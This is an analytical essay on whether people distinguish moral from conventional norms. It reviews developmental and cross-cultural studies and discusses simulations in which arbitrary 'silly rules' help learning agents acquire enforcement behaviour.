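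In 2008, Wright and colleagues asked people directly whether issues were moral, after telling them to call an issue moral if its rightness or wrongness was "non-negotiable and objectively grounded". According to Stich, 10 per cent of participants classified rape as a nonmoral issue, and 72 per cent said the same of the death penalty. It is much more likely that people understood the instruction in different ways than that one in ten thought rape was a matter of personal taste. Turiel's indirect questions avoid this problem, and they work with young children and in languages that have no good equivalent of "moral".

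Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues combined the two approaches in studies from 2016 and 2020. They presented participants in non-Western societies with acts like Haidt's, including defecating in a Buddhist temple, and asked whether anyone was harmed, followed by questions very close to Turiel's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that participants often said an act harmed nobody but would still be wrong even if it were permitted, and wrong in other places too. The objection about punishment doesn't apply to these studies, though two are too few to establish how common such judgments are.

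Turiel's own research had already found a similar case. In 1991, Turiel, Hildebrandt and Wainryb asked American high school and college students about abortion, pornography, homosexuality and incest. Opponents of abortion usually cited harm to the unborn child, as domain theory predicts. But many students said that incest was wrong in every country, regardless of the law, and typically justified this by appealing to custom, religion, or what was biologically or psychologically normal. Turiel and his colleagues chose not to call these judgments moral, partly because they thought it more precise to keep the word for typical cases involving harm, unfairness or rights. That is a legitimate use of the word, but if "moral" applies only to such cases by definition, it is no longer a discovery that moral judgments concern harm.

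Another possible reply is that people perceive harm even when they deny it. Schein and Gray (2017), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, reject the idea that a wrong can seem intuitively harmless, and emphasise that perceptions of harm can be flexible. Someone might vaguely feel that cleaning a toilet with the flag injures the nation, but say that nobody was hurt because they can't name a victim. This may be true of some participants. But testing the reply requires a measure of perceived harm that doesn't rely on the condemnation itself, because otherwise no judgment could count against it.

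### Difficult questions and social class

Royzman, Landy and Goodwin (2014) suggested that the class difference might come from reasoning rather than values. To judge whether an offence is conventional, a person has to separate harm that would remain if everyone accepted the act from harm that exists only because people object to it. For example, torturing a puppy would hurt it in any society, whereas wearing pajamas to the office may upset colleagues but wouldn't in a society where everyone did it.

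Royzman and his colleagues asked participants to imagine a country whose people had all decided together that an act was OK. Participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures how readily people check the first answer that comes to mind. Those with lower scores were more likely to say that wearing pajamas to work would be wrong even in the imaginary country. The researchers speculated that Haidt's poorer participants had moralised harmless acts for the same reason, since other research links poverty to worse performance on cognitive tests.

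They didn't compare people of different classes, so this explanation of Haidt's result remains a guess. Some people may also have understood the question and rejected its premise, because they don't think a vote can make disrespect acceptable. If the explanation is right, unconditional answers about harmless acts would be weaker evidence against domain theory, but domain theorists also couldn't treat the expected answers as evidence of a distinction that everyone draws easily from the age of four.

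### Disgusting table manners

Shaun Nichols thinks harm rules seem special because suffering arouses strong emotion. If so, people should also treat other rules as more than conventions when breaking them arouses strong emotion. Nichols (2002) tested this with a story about Bill, who spits in his glass of water at a dinner party before drinking it. Participants judged this more like hitting than like wearing pajamas to school, and many thought it would be wrong even if the hosts had allowed it. The reason they gave was that spitting is disgusting, not that it hurts anyone.

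In a second experiment, participants also completed a questionnaire about how easily things disgust them. Those less prone to disgust were more likely to say the hosts could make spitting acceptable.

Royzman, Leeman and Baron (2009) repeated the story and asked whether Bill's behaviour negatively affected anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 71 per cent of participants thought it affected the other guests, and that these participants were more likely to condemn Bill even if the hosts had permitted his behaviour. Royzman and his colleagues also suspected that thinking about Bill had influenced the answers to Nichols's questionnaire, so they gave it to people two weeks before the story. Disgust sensitivity then did not correlate with whether people thought the act would be wrong without a norm against it, or in a country that accepted it, but ratings of harm did. Royzman,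 Goodwin and Leeman (2011) report that beliefs about harm, broadly construed, also best predicted who moralised sibling incest.

This appears to contradict Haidt, who found that emotion was the better predictor. The wording may explain part of the difference. Haidt asked whether anyone was hurt, and most people would say that a guest who loses her appetite has been negatively affected but not hurt. If any negative effect counts as harm, many breaches of convention are harmful too. A child who wears pajamas to school may distract the class, and a pupil who uses a teacher's first name may offend her. As domain theorists broaden the idea of harm, it becomes less useful for separating moral rules from conventions.

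The correlation also does not show which judgment came first. People who see that the other guests are upset may condemn Bill for that reason, but people who already think he behaved badly may look for someone he affected. Royzman's evidence against Nichols, whose questionnaire lost its predictive power when people took it earlier, is therefore stronger than his evidence that harm is the cause.

### Whipping, slavery and spanking

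These disputes all concern acts that people condemn even though they cause no obvious harm. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007), Kelly, Stich and colleagues tested the other prediction, that people condemn harmful acts whatever the local rules are. They pointed out that earlier researchers had asked only about playground harms such as hair-pulling, even when the participants were imprisoned murderers.

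Their online survey had 1,635 adult participants, about 16 per cent of them living outside the United States. Each participant read one story and said whether the act was OK, then answered again after a change to the rules, the time or the place. The table gives the percentage who said it was OK in each version. The figures for the drunken sailor come from Kelly and Stich.

| Act | More lenient version | OK | Stricter version | OK |
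|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing commandos in training | Not forbidden | 58% | Forbidden | 9% |
| Hitting | Not forbidden | 52% | Forbidden | 14% |
| A teacher spanking a disruptive pupil | Not forbidden | 44% | Forbidden | 5% |
| Whipping | Not forbidden | 22% | Forbidden | 6% |
| Abusing a prisoner | Not forbidden | 15% | Forbidden | 1% |
| Pulling hair | Not forbidden | 14% | Forbidden | 4% |
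| Whipping a drunken sailor | 300 years ago | 51% | In 2004 | 10% |
| Keeping slaves | Ancient Greece and Rome | 11% | The American South | 7% |
| Eating dead relatives at a funeral | In a foreign culture | 74% | In Northern California | 56% |

Permission made a difference in all six stories about authority, but the size of the effect varied widely. Without any prohibition, 85 per cent of respondents still rejected abusing a prisoner and 86 per cent rejected pulling hair. About nine people in ten condemned slavery in both settings, with a gap of four percentage points, though Kelly and his colleagues call this result dramatic. The best evidence against domain theory comes from the stories about the commandos, the hitting, the spanking and the sailor.

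The funeral story tested a prediction of Nichols's theory, that disgust leads people to apply a rule everywhere. Contrary to that prediction, participants condemned cannibalism less readily abroad than in California. However, most accepted it in both places, so it may have disgusted them less than the researchers assumed.

Kelly and colleagues mention in a footnote that the order of the two versions significantly affected answers in all but three of their scenarios, and that they don't know how to interpret this. Kelly and Stich say the sailor story was an exception.

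A larger problem is that many participants may have thought the harm was justified, since a brutal mock interrogation may help commandos cope if an enemy captures them. Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza raised this objection in 2009, and Stich, Fessler and Kelly responded in *On the Morality of Harm*. *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial* (Piazza and Sousa, 2016) proposes a narrower version of Turiel's hypothesis, in which people treat harm as wrong everywhere and regardless of authority when they think it is unjust and violates basic rights.

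The spanking story shows why the difference matters. A teacher who spanks a child when the law and the head teacher forbid it is also disobeying them. Someone who sees nothing wrong with spanking could therefore call it OK when allowed and not OK when forbidden, just because of the disobedience. This person isn't saying that permission excuses an injustice, because they never thought spanking was unjust. But their answers still count against the original claim that harm is enough to make a rule moral.

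The answers about the sailor are ambiguous in another way. A participant who said it was OK for an officer to whip the sailor 300 years ago may have meant that whipping was right at the time. But she may only have meant that the officer wasn't to blame, since almost everyone around him approved of the practice. She would be treating the rule against whipping as a convention only if she meant the first.

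### Rape and wife-beating in seven societies

A later study, *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett, Kanovsky and colleagues, 2015), dealt with the objection about justified harm by using acts such as rape and a man battering his wife without provocation. People in California, a Ukrainian village and five small-scale societies, including the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Shuar of Ecuador, rated seven such acts on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". They then rated each act again, supposing that a local authority approved, that it had happened long ago, or that it had happened far away.

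Fessler and his colleagues expected condemnation to weaken in all three cases. In their view, people evolved to condemn wrongdoing mainly because doing so improved their standing with those around them, and there is less to gain from condemning a distant crime or one that a powerful neighbour has approved. They call this weakening moral parochialism, and they found it in all seven societies.

Piazza and Sousa reanalysed the data by counting how many people changed their minds. Each range below gives the lowest and highest figures among the seven societies.

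| Change to the story | Still rated the act bad or extremely bad | Did not soften their rating at all |
|---|---|---|
| A local authority approved | 86–98% | 69–83% |
| It happened long ago | 77–97% | 56–81% |
| It happened far away | 83–98% | 57–82% |

In every society a clear majority still condemned these acts, and more than half didn't soften their judgment at all. Piazza and Sousa conclude that the results support their hypothesis. They add that some people who changed their verdict may have assumed that the authority knew of a good reason for the act. Nobody asked participants how unjust they thought the act was before or after the change, so this explanation is untested.

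Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016), in *Moral parochialism misunderstood*, reply that their hypothesis never required most people to change their ratings. It predicts only that those who do will usually soften them. On average, people who softened their ratings outnumbered those who hardened them by more than four to one when an authority approved, nine to one when the act was long ago, and eleven to one when it was far away. When they counted only whether people thought the act was bad, the pattern disappeared in just one society. They compare their brief stories to rubber snakes. If a quarter of people everywhere feared rubber snakes but not frayed electrical cords, that would suggest an evolved fear of real snakes.

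The ratios probably exaggerate the effect, because people who first answer "extremely bad" can't become harsher, so any careless change in their second answer looks like softening. The two sides' conclusions are largely compatible, since people may condemn a distant rape a little less strongly and still think it was wrong.

The number of people who stopped condemning the act matters more for the moral–conventional distinction than the number who condemned it less. Permission is supposed to make a breach of convention acceptable, but here it rarely made the act acceptable. The survey is therefore weak evidence against domain theory, although Stich, one of the researchers, has used it to argue against the theory. A full test of claim 3, that the mind doesn't treat moral norms as a special kind, would also require asking the same questions about local rules of dress and manners.

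### Kumar's defence of the distinction

The philosopher Victor Kumar accepts exceptions but thinks the distinction still holds. He treats moral judgment as a natural kind, a category in the world whose nature science can discover, like gold. Chemists began with clear samples of gold, looked for properties that the samples shared and other metals lacked, and eventually found why those properties occur together. Similarly, a psychologist can begin with clear cases of moral judgment, such as the judgment that unprovoked hitting is wrong. If people who make such judgments usually think the act would be wrong even with permission, in other places and at other times, those features may be what makes a judgment moral.

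This answers the complaint that Turiel simply picked his criteria from an unresolved philosophical debate, because evidence that the features occur together would justify the choice. Kumar adds that the clustering "is not supposed to be exceptionless". A category can have exceptions, as the category of birds does with penguins, which can't fly.

The defence requires authority independence and generalizability to occur together, but it doesn't require harm. Berniūnas's participants showed this whole moral pattern when they said that a harmless act would be wrong even with permission and in other places. Their answers count against Turiel's view of which acts fall in the moral domain, but they support Kumar's view that there is a distinct kind of moral judgment.

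The survey by Kelly and colleagues also provides little evidence about clustering. Each participant answered a question about permission or one about a different time or place, but not both, so the survey can't show whether the people who thought a rule depended on authority also thought it was local. The judgments of Orthodox Jewish children are better counterexamples. They considered certain religious rules binding only on Jews, but thought no authority could change them.

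Nobody knows how common such exceptions are, because researchers have mostly asked about offences they already regarded as clear cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists others that people around the world take very seriously but that these studies have mostly ignored, including blasphemy, speaking ill of the dead, marrying a cousin and failing to circumcise one's sons. If most of these had one feature without the other, Kumar's cluster would seem to result from researchers' choice of examples.

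Research on psychopaths once seemed to support the distinction in a different way. If moral judgment has its own psychological basis, some people might lose it and still understand ordinary rules. James Blair (1995) reported that ten psychopathic prisoners responded to moral and conventional offences in the same way, while ten other prisoners distinguished them. A larger study gives no reason to think that psychopaths lack the distinction. Aharoni and colleagues (2012) tested 109 prisoners with questions about authority independence and found that overall psychopathy scores didn't predict performance.

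Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, argues that moral judgments are not a distinct kind of normative judgment. He accepts that people consider some norms more important than others, but thinks this depends more on the context in which they consider a norm than on what the norm is about. His view fits the finding that children stopped distinguishing moral from conventional offences when researchers matched them for seriousness. It fits less well with the answers of people who thought wearing pajamas to school was worse than stealing a pencil. If those people also thought that a teacher could allow the pajamas but not the theft, importance can't be the only difference between moral and conventional norms.

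### What the rival theories predict

The theories in these disputes disagree about when people will call an act wrong regardless of the local rules.

| Theory | Prediction | Main evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain theory | People do so for harm, injustice and violations of rights, and not for other offences | Many people judged incest and other acts in this way without citing harm |
| Piazza and Sousa's version | People do so for harm that they consider unjust | A minority in each society changed their verdict on rape or battery |
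| Nichols's theory | People do so when an offence arouses strong emotion | Proneness to disgust didn't predict answers when people reported it two weeks earlier |
| Sripada and Stich's single norm system | People do so for any norm they have internalised, with no tendency for their other answers to follow | In dozens of studies, answers about familiar offences fall into two regular patterns |
| Claim 3 in its strictest form | People answer alike about all norms | Most Western participants, and children in several other countries, answer differently about hitting and dress |

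Domain theory's prediction about harmless acts is the weakest, because the evidence against it comes from Turiel's own laboratory as well as from his critics. Its prediction about harmful acts holds up fairly well if Piazza and Sousa are right to restrict it to injustice. But this restriction could make the prediction trivial. If people call a harm unjust only after deciding that nothing could excuse it, the judgment that it is unjust can't explain that decision. To rule this out, researchers would have to measure the two judgments separately.

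Kelly and Stich argue that the surveys favour the theory of a single norm system, which allows almost any combination of answers. An internalised norm motivates people whether or not an authority backs it, so they should judge it to be independent of authority. But it may apply to everyone or only to one caste, and breaking it may be serious or trivial. The theory holds that other rules, which people follow out of prudence or fear of punishment, are stored elsewhere in the mind.

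This flexibility lets the theory accommodate the widow's fish and the sailor's whipping, but it also means that few results could have counted against it. Suppose that American adults have internalised the rule against wearing pajamas to the office, and disapprove of people who break it. The theory then implies that they should think an employer couldn't permit pajamas, but most would surely say that an employer could. Its defenders can reply that people haven't internalised dress codes. But then the mind does sort rules into two groups, those that depend on authority and those that don't, and they need to explain why rules against hitting so regularly end up in one group and rules about pajamas in the other.

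The surveys are therefore evidence against the view that harm separates moral norms from conventional ones, but they don't show that people treat all norms alike. Leibo and colleagues overstate the cross-cultural evidence when they cite it as having already rebutted Turiel. The evidence from Bhubaneswar comes closest to what the strictest version of claim 3 predicts, because people there seemed to regard hardly any rules as conventional. But Shweder didn't ask about permission from an authority, so even that result is uncertain.

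The theory of appropriateness doesn't need claim 3 in this form. It is compatible with the view that people learn which norms to treat as unconditional from how others talk about them, which would lead us to expect the differences between social classes within one city. The results from the seven societies are harder to explain. Tsimane villagers and Californians have very different histories, yet large majorities of both said that rape and unprovoked battery would still be wrong if an authority approved. A conventionalist has to suppose that all seven communities came to talk about such acts as wrong no matter who permits them. Competition between groups might explain why they all forbid such violence, but a group could forbid it just as effectively while believing that its elders could allow it.

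## Experiments in which pointless rules help learning agents

Every society seems to have plenty of rules that take effort to enforce and do nobody any good, such as rules about hats, hair, hand gestures and which healthy foods are forbidden. This is surprising, because competition between groups should tend to eliminate such rules. Two computer models suggest that pointless rules can benefit a group indirectly, by helping it to enforce the rules that matter. A conventionalist might take this as evidence that pointless rules and vital ones are the same kind of thing, but whether it supports that conclusion depends on how the models work.

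### Silly rules as a source of information

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule important if following it directly benefits someone else, as when drivers keep to a speed limit. A silly rule has no such benefit, although it may mean a great deal to the people who follow it. The paper's example comes from the Awá, a hunting people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, and they smoke the feathers over a grill, which seems unnecessary. On nine hunting trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine. One man makes much longer arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him.

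To explain why a group might keep such rules, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues adapt Hadfield and Weingast's model of enforcement without a court or police force. The simulation pairs members at random, one as a potential victim and the other as a bystander. An outsider then obeys a rule if the bystander is someone who punishes violations, and breaks it otherwise. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys and loses 1 otherwise. If the rule is silly, the victim gets 0 either way. Members can leave the group for a payoff of 0, so staying is worthwhile only if more than half of the others are punishers.

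Nobody knows the true share of punishers, but members learn from each encounter because punishers signal what they are, at a small loss to themselves. Suppose a member thinks that 60 per cent of the group are punishers. If her estimate has the weight of 50 past encounters, meeting one non-punisher lowers it only to 30/51, or 59 per cent. But if something has made her less confident, so that the estimate has the weight of only two encounters, the same meeting lowers it to 1.2/3, or 40 per cent, and she may leave a group that is still worth belonging to.

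Silly rules give her more encounters to learn from. If they govern nine out of ten interactions, she meets ten bystanders for every one she would otherwise have met. If six of the ten are punishers, her estimate returns to 60 per cent, and she has risked a loss only once.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members whose confidence had been shaken in this way. When signalling burdened members only slightly and nine in ten interactions involved silly rules, about three quarters of the groups still existed after 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. The researchers then lowered the true share of punishers to 40 per cent, which made leaving the better choice for members. Groups with many silly rules now broke up sooner because their members learned more quickly that there were too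 few punishers.

This works only if silly rules place a small burden on members. When 60 per cent of members are punishers, a potential victim of an important violation gains 0.2 on average. A member is the potential victim half the time, so she gains 0.1 on average from each important interaction. If she is a punisher and loses 0.02 with each signal, she loses 0.2 over ten signals and is better off leaving. With losses of 0.02 per signal, groups with many silly rules soon collapsed, even when their members had not lost confidence.

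The model also leaves out the burden of obeying, such as the Awá men's four hours a day, because only outsiders ever have to obey or break a rule. And it assumes that a person who punishes one kind of violation punishes every kind. If some neighbours scold people for bare heads but ignore theft, their scolding is weak evidence that anyone's goods are safe.

### The berry world

In that model, punishing takes no skill. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studied what happens when agents have to learn how to punish. "Spurious normativity" is their term for having silly rules among those a group enforces. Their reinforcement learning agents begin by acting at random.

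Eight agents at a time, from a population of 12, look for berries in a small two-dimensional world. There are 24 types of berry, each a different colour, and a berry is normally worth 4 points. Berries are plentiful, so the agents don't compete for them. One type is poisonous. The poison takes effect 100 time steps after an agent eats the berry, and from then on each berry gives that agent only 1 point. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it can't easily learn which one caused the loss.

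A taboo on the poisonous berry can help by attaching a penalty that comes much sooner after the act. An agent that eats a taboo berry is marked by a change of colour that only the other agents can see, and they can fire a "punishing beam" at it. A hit removes the mark. In an earlier draft, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) explain that the mark is hidden from the agent itself because an agent that saw itself change colour could immediately tell which berry had caused the change.

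The researchers compared three conditions.

| Condition | Taboo berries |
|---|---|
| No rules | None |
| Important rule | The poisonous berry |
| Silly rule | The poisonous berry and one harmless berry |

The third condition therefore contains both rules, despite its name.

### What one punishment costs

An agent that fires the beam at another agent loses 20 points, and the agent it hits loses 35. If the target carries a mark, the punisher also receives 35 points.

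| Target | Punisher | Target's loss | Effect on the group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has eaten a taboo berry | 35 − 20 = +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Has not eaten a taboo berry | −20 | −35 | −55 |

An agent that eats a taboo berry gains 4 points but loses 35 if a neighbour punishes it, which leaves it 31 points down. Even if neighbours punished only one violation in eight, the agent would do better to leave taboo berries alone, because the average penalty of 35/8 points per berry is more than 4.

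The punisher gains 15 points, slightly less than the value of four berries, so chasing an offender is not worthwhile if the agent could have eaten four berries in the same time. Punishing an unmarked target by mistake loses 20 points. An agent that fires without being sure of its target therefore gains points on average only if the target is marked more than about 57 per cent of the time (0.57 × 15 ≈ 0.43 × 20).

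Even a correct punishment lowers the group's total score by 20 points. A healthy agent gets 3 more points from each berry than a poisoned one, so the punishment has to keep some agent healthy for at least seven berries to make up for the loss. Punishing an agent for eating the harmless berry doesn't directly prevent any poisoning, so on its own it only lowers the group's score.

### Learning to punish, then to comply

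The agents learned to avoid the poison in the two conditions with rules, but never in the condition without them. Once the early learning was over, the groups with rules also earned more total reward than those without, even with the losses from punishment subtracted.

The agents first stopped firing at unmarked agents, a mistake that had lost them points. Then they got better at hitting marked ones, so the number of correct punishments rose. They started eating fewer taboo berries only after that, because an agent can't learn from punishment to avoid a berry until other agents punish reliably. Punishments then fell again because there were fewer offenders.

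This order explains how the silly rule helps. With two taboo berries, agents break taboos more often at first, which gives the others more practice at punishing. Agents spot a marked agent, approach it and aim the beam in the same way whichever berry it ate, so practice at enforcing one taboo carries over to the other. Learning to comply doesn't carry over, because an agent has to learn separately which colours to avoid. Later in training, agents in the silly-rule condition ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents in the important-rule condition, even though they had two types to avoid instead of one.

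Köster and colleagues also tested agents individually, in a room containing only one berry or one marked agent, for up to 30 time steps. Agents from the silly-rule condition were quicker to punish the marked agent and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry. This shows that the individual agents had learned different behaviour, and weren't just responding to more orderly neighbours.

### How large the benefit was

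The silly rule reduced poisoning over most of training but raised the group's total points only in the middle of training. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten equal periods and compared 15 populations in each of the two conditions with rules. The silly-rule populations earned significantly more points in three periods. The last column below gives the results in standard deviations, which measure how much populations in the same condition differed from each other.

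| Period of training | Test statistic (*t*) | *p* | Approximate difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 3.94 | 0.0005 | 1.4 |
| Fifth | 3.26 | 0.003 | 1.2 |
| Sixth | 2.43 | 0.022 | 0.9 |

These differences are large, although the third could be due to chance after correcting for the ten comparisons. A preprint, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), reports the same statistics and also places the benefit in the middle stages of learning. It suggests that the benefit may disappear later because of the burden of upholding a useless taboo, or because agents avoid poison in clumsy ways, such as moving more slowly.

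The preprint also reports that some populations with only the important rule relapsed into punishing innocent agents, while populations with the extra taboo did not. The benefit of the extra taboo tended to be larger with more agents, more types of berry or a longer delay before the poison took effect, but none of these trends was steady. Among the group sizes tested, from six to ten, the benefit was largest at the standard size of eight, so the main result may be somewhat larger than one would find in other settings.

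The evidence that practice at punishing causes the benefit is good but incomplete. Among populations with only the important rule, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent much less time poisoned in the second fifth (a correlation of −0.79). In the silly-rule condition the correlation was −0.39, which could be due to chance with only 15 populations. Tests of agents in the empty room gave similar correlations of −0.86 and −0.46. But populations that learn quickly may be better at everything. A more direct test would train some agents to punish before they encountered the poisonous berry, then see whether their groups learned to avoid it sooner.

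### Whether people need the practice

*Rethinking Norm Psychology* describes the opposite order in children, with early compliance coming first and early enforcement building on it. People tend to like what is familiar and dislike the unexpected, so a child who sees someone behave unusually may feel bad and become unfriendly. This kind of enforcement takes very little practice, which fits the finding that two- and three-year-olds object when someone breaks a rule the children have seen in action only once.

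Adults need more skill than this. In 2024, Leibo and colleagues cited the berry experiment to support the point that people have to learn when to sanction, how harshly, and what others will recognise as a sanction. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that informal rules about enforcement vary substantially between societies, which also suggests that people learn them.

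But if the right sanction depends on the offence, practice will carry over less well than it does in the berry world, where the same beam punishes every offence. Larry Nucci and Maria Nucci found that schoolchildren often ridiculed breaches of convention but responded to moral offences by pointing out the injury or unfairness. So practice at mocking strange clothes may not make a child better at standing up to a bully.

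In Köster and colleagues' experiments, all the agents in a population started learning together, and the silly rule sped up a stage at which nobody yet punished well. A child usually joins a community where adults already punish well. Silly rules might still help her if people often broke them but rarely broke important rules, since she would otherwise have few chances to see or practise enforcement. The experiments didn't test this.

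### Norms that the environment supplies

The researchers chose which berries were taboo, and the simulation marks every agent that eats one. No norm emerges from the agents' own behaviour, which the 2020 preprint calls a clear limitation. The simulation also supplies the reward for punishing. If every agent stopped punishing those that ate the harmless berry, the simulation would still mark them, and the next agent to punish one would still earn 15 points. But a rule that people must wear hats would soon disappear if everyone stopped disapproving of bare heads.

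For the same reason, neither taboo is a convention in Leibo and colleagues' sense. An agent fires at marked neighbours because doing so has earned it points, not because of precedent, and it would learn to do so even if no other agent ever had.

Leibo and Köster worked on both the berry experiment and the 2026 theory. Even so, Leibo and colleagues list the experiment among the rational-choice theories they want to replace, because it treats sanctions as changes to payoffs rather than as information. In a blog post with the same title as the published paper, Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) had presented their method as an alternative to game theory because the agents have to learn how to carry out their choices. This is a real difference, but a modeller still has to set the payoffs.

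A defender can reply that the researchers had to set the rules themselves so that they could vary which rules a group had and see how this affected learning. Newcomers to a real society also find rules already in place. Köster and colleagues compare their set-up to medieval Iceland, where an official declared what the law was but ordinary people had to enforce it. They also suggest where a reward for punishing could come from, such as conformity combined with punishment of those who don't punish, or gratitude from a victim who gets help retaliating.

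This defends the experiment well as a study of learning. But claim 2 says that the content of rules could have been different, and an experiment that fixes that content can't show this. The models in which sanctions can stabilise almost any rule support the claim better, and other experiments let agents learn for themselves which acts their group sanctions.

### Two rules that the agents cannot tell apart

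Breaking either taboo brings the same mark, the same penalty for the eater and the same reward for the punisher. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that the two taboos are equivalent from an agent's point of view unless it has learned how the poison works. In the no-rules condition, no population learned to avoid the poison from its effects alone. So when agents enforce the two taboos in the same way, they do so because the researchers gave both taboos the same mark and payoffs.

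The result therefore can't count against domain theory, because the berry world has no victims, while real preschoolers can see how victims react. Suppose that children heard the same buzzer whenever anyone hit a classmate or wore pajamas to school, and never saw a victim cry. If they then treated the two offences alike, that wouldn't show that ordinary children do.

One reply is that many real rules are just as hard to tell apart. Some Latin American communities add a handful of ash to the pot when they cook maize. Most people there can't explain why, except to say that it is their tradition, but the ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, a disease that can be fatal. If the same people also have a rule about which hand to eat with, they can't easily work out which rule protects their health. Cases like this make it plausible that people often have trouble distinguishing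 important rules from silly ones, as Leibo and colleagues assume.

However, the reply covers only rules whose benefits are hidden. The berry world is difficult because the harm comes long after the act, with many other events in between. Hitting hurts immediately, and both the attacker and any onlookers can see it. Turiel built his theory on cases like this. He could accept that people learn the maize rule purely from tradition and still hold that a child can find out for herself what is wrong with hitting.

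### Whom the poison harms

An agent that eats the poisonous berry harms only itself. Domain theorists class rules against harming oneself as prudential rather than moral, like rules about wearing a coat in winter or not running with scissors. The experiment therefore compares a prudential rule with a pointless one and contains no moral rule.

In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted a rule as important only if it directly benefits someone other than the person who complies. By that definition, the poison taboo isn't important, and both berry taboos are silly. The later experiment uses "important" more broadly, for a rule that directly affects anyone's welfare, including that of the person who follows it.

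A defender could say that it makes no difference who suffers. Suppose the poisonous berry gave off fumes that reduced the neighbours' points instead of the eater's. The eater's only reason to avoid it would then be to escape punishment. Practice at punishing should matter at least as much as before, so the silly rule would probably still help.

That seems right about the silly rule's benefit. But if the fumes worked quickly, the change would also let the agents tell the rules apart. An agent could learn to connect its own losses with a neighbour eating pink berries, and to keep its distance. It might even fire at such neighbours when they carried no mark, if this saved it more than the 20 points it lost by firing. It would have no reason to avoid or fire at an agent that ate the harmless taboo berry. Such an experiment would be a much better test of claim 3, that the mind does not treat moral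 norms as a special kind, because the agents would at least be able to treat the two rules differently.

### Why the silly rule needs an important one

The silly rule raises the group's total only because there is also poison to avoid. Köster and colleagues didn't test the silly rule by itself, but under their payoffs it couldn't help, because each correct punishment would lower the group's total by 20 points without making any agent healthier. Their explanation therefore requires that one of the two rules matter for reasons unrelated to enforcement.

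The two taboos also differ in how arbitrary they are. The silly rule could have banned any of the other 22 harmless berries and given the agents the same practice, but if the important taboo had banned a harmless berry instead of the poisonous one, the agents would have gone on poisoning themselves. The important taboo is therefore a clear counterexample to the strong reading of claim 2, which holds that the opposite of every norm would have served just as well.

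Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the same difference in real societies. They think silly rules can vary from place to place for any reason or none, while important rules are likely to vary only when something causes them to. They warn that an AI system that ignored this would poorly predict which rules it would find elsewhere and would make bad compromises. If it could not follow every rule, it might relax road safety rules as much as dress rules.

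A conventionalist can answer that only someone who already knows which berry is poisonous can see this difference. The agents learn both taboos through the same punishments and follow both for the same reason. Claim 3 is about how people think about norms, and people can think of two rules in the same way even when the rules have very different effects. This answer is correct, so the silly rule's dependence on an important one is no argument against claim 3. But it also means that a conventionalist can't conclude that two rules are equally arbitrary because agents enforce them in the same way.

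The silly rule helps by giving the agents extra practice, not by being pointless. A taboo on a second poisonous berry would presumably have given them as much practice and also prevented some poisoning. Köster and colleagues compared one useful rule with one useful rule plus a pointless one, but not with two useful rules. Pointless rules may still have an advantage in real life, because practising on them is safer. For example, people can learn from a drill what to do in a fire, without anyone having to start a fire. But this advantage matters only if breaches of the important rules are too rare or too dangerous to provide enough practice themselves.

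### When the punishment stops

Turiel's interviewers asked whether an act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Agents can't answer that question, but researchers could turn off the marks and the rewards for punishing and see whether the agents kept avoiding the taboo berries. Nobody ran this test in the berry world. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests a similar way to measure how far a norm motivates someone for its own sake, which is to see how much their compliance depends on outside rewards.

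The closest evidence comes from the agents in the empty room, which avoided the taboo berries, including the harmless one, although nobody was there to punish them. A defender could compare this to a consolidated norm, which in Leibo and colleagues' theory continues to guide people even when they expect no sanction. But the researchers had switched off learning for these tests, so the agents couldn't have learned that eating the berries no longer led to punishment. The tests therefore show that the agents had acquired a habit, but don't show how long it would last.

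If learning continued, both habits would probably fade. Agents sometimes try actions that they usually avoid, and an agent that ate a taboo berry would now gain 4 points without a penalty. The poisonous berry would eventually harm it, but the no-rules agents never learned from the poison's effects alone to avoid it. The two taboos might therefore disappear at about the same rate. That wouldn't show that moral rules are conventions, because the agents would abandon the poison taboo out of ignorance.

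If the poison instead took effect after only a few steps, agents could learn about it for themselves. Once the enforcers were gone, they would probably keep avoiding the poisonous berry but go back to eating the harmless one. This would resemble the pattern Turiel found in children, with only one of the rules surviving. But it wouldn't support domain theory either, since the agents would only be protecting themselves. The surviving rule would have to protect somebody else to count as evidence of anything like moral judgment.

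A conventionalist could object that the test is unfair to the agents because they have no language, so they can't learn from what others say which rules to treat as unconditional. If so, an agent's failure to distinguish the two rules is not evidence that people fail to distinguish them, and the experiment neither supports nor weakens claim 3.

### What the results support

In their 2021 draft, Köster and colleagues emphasise that their agents had no mental model of rules, violations or punishment and still learned to enforce the taboos. This supports the part of claim 1 that says an individual can learn to enforce and obey a rule from other individuals' reactions, and can benefit from it, without any idea what the rule is for. The experiment doesn't show that people learn every norm this way, since its agents had no other way to learn one. Researchers have since used silly rules to study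 this kind of learning in language models. *Reading the Room* (2026) gives models 48 norms that are unlikely to appear in their training text, so the models have to learn them from a community's behaviour.

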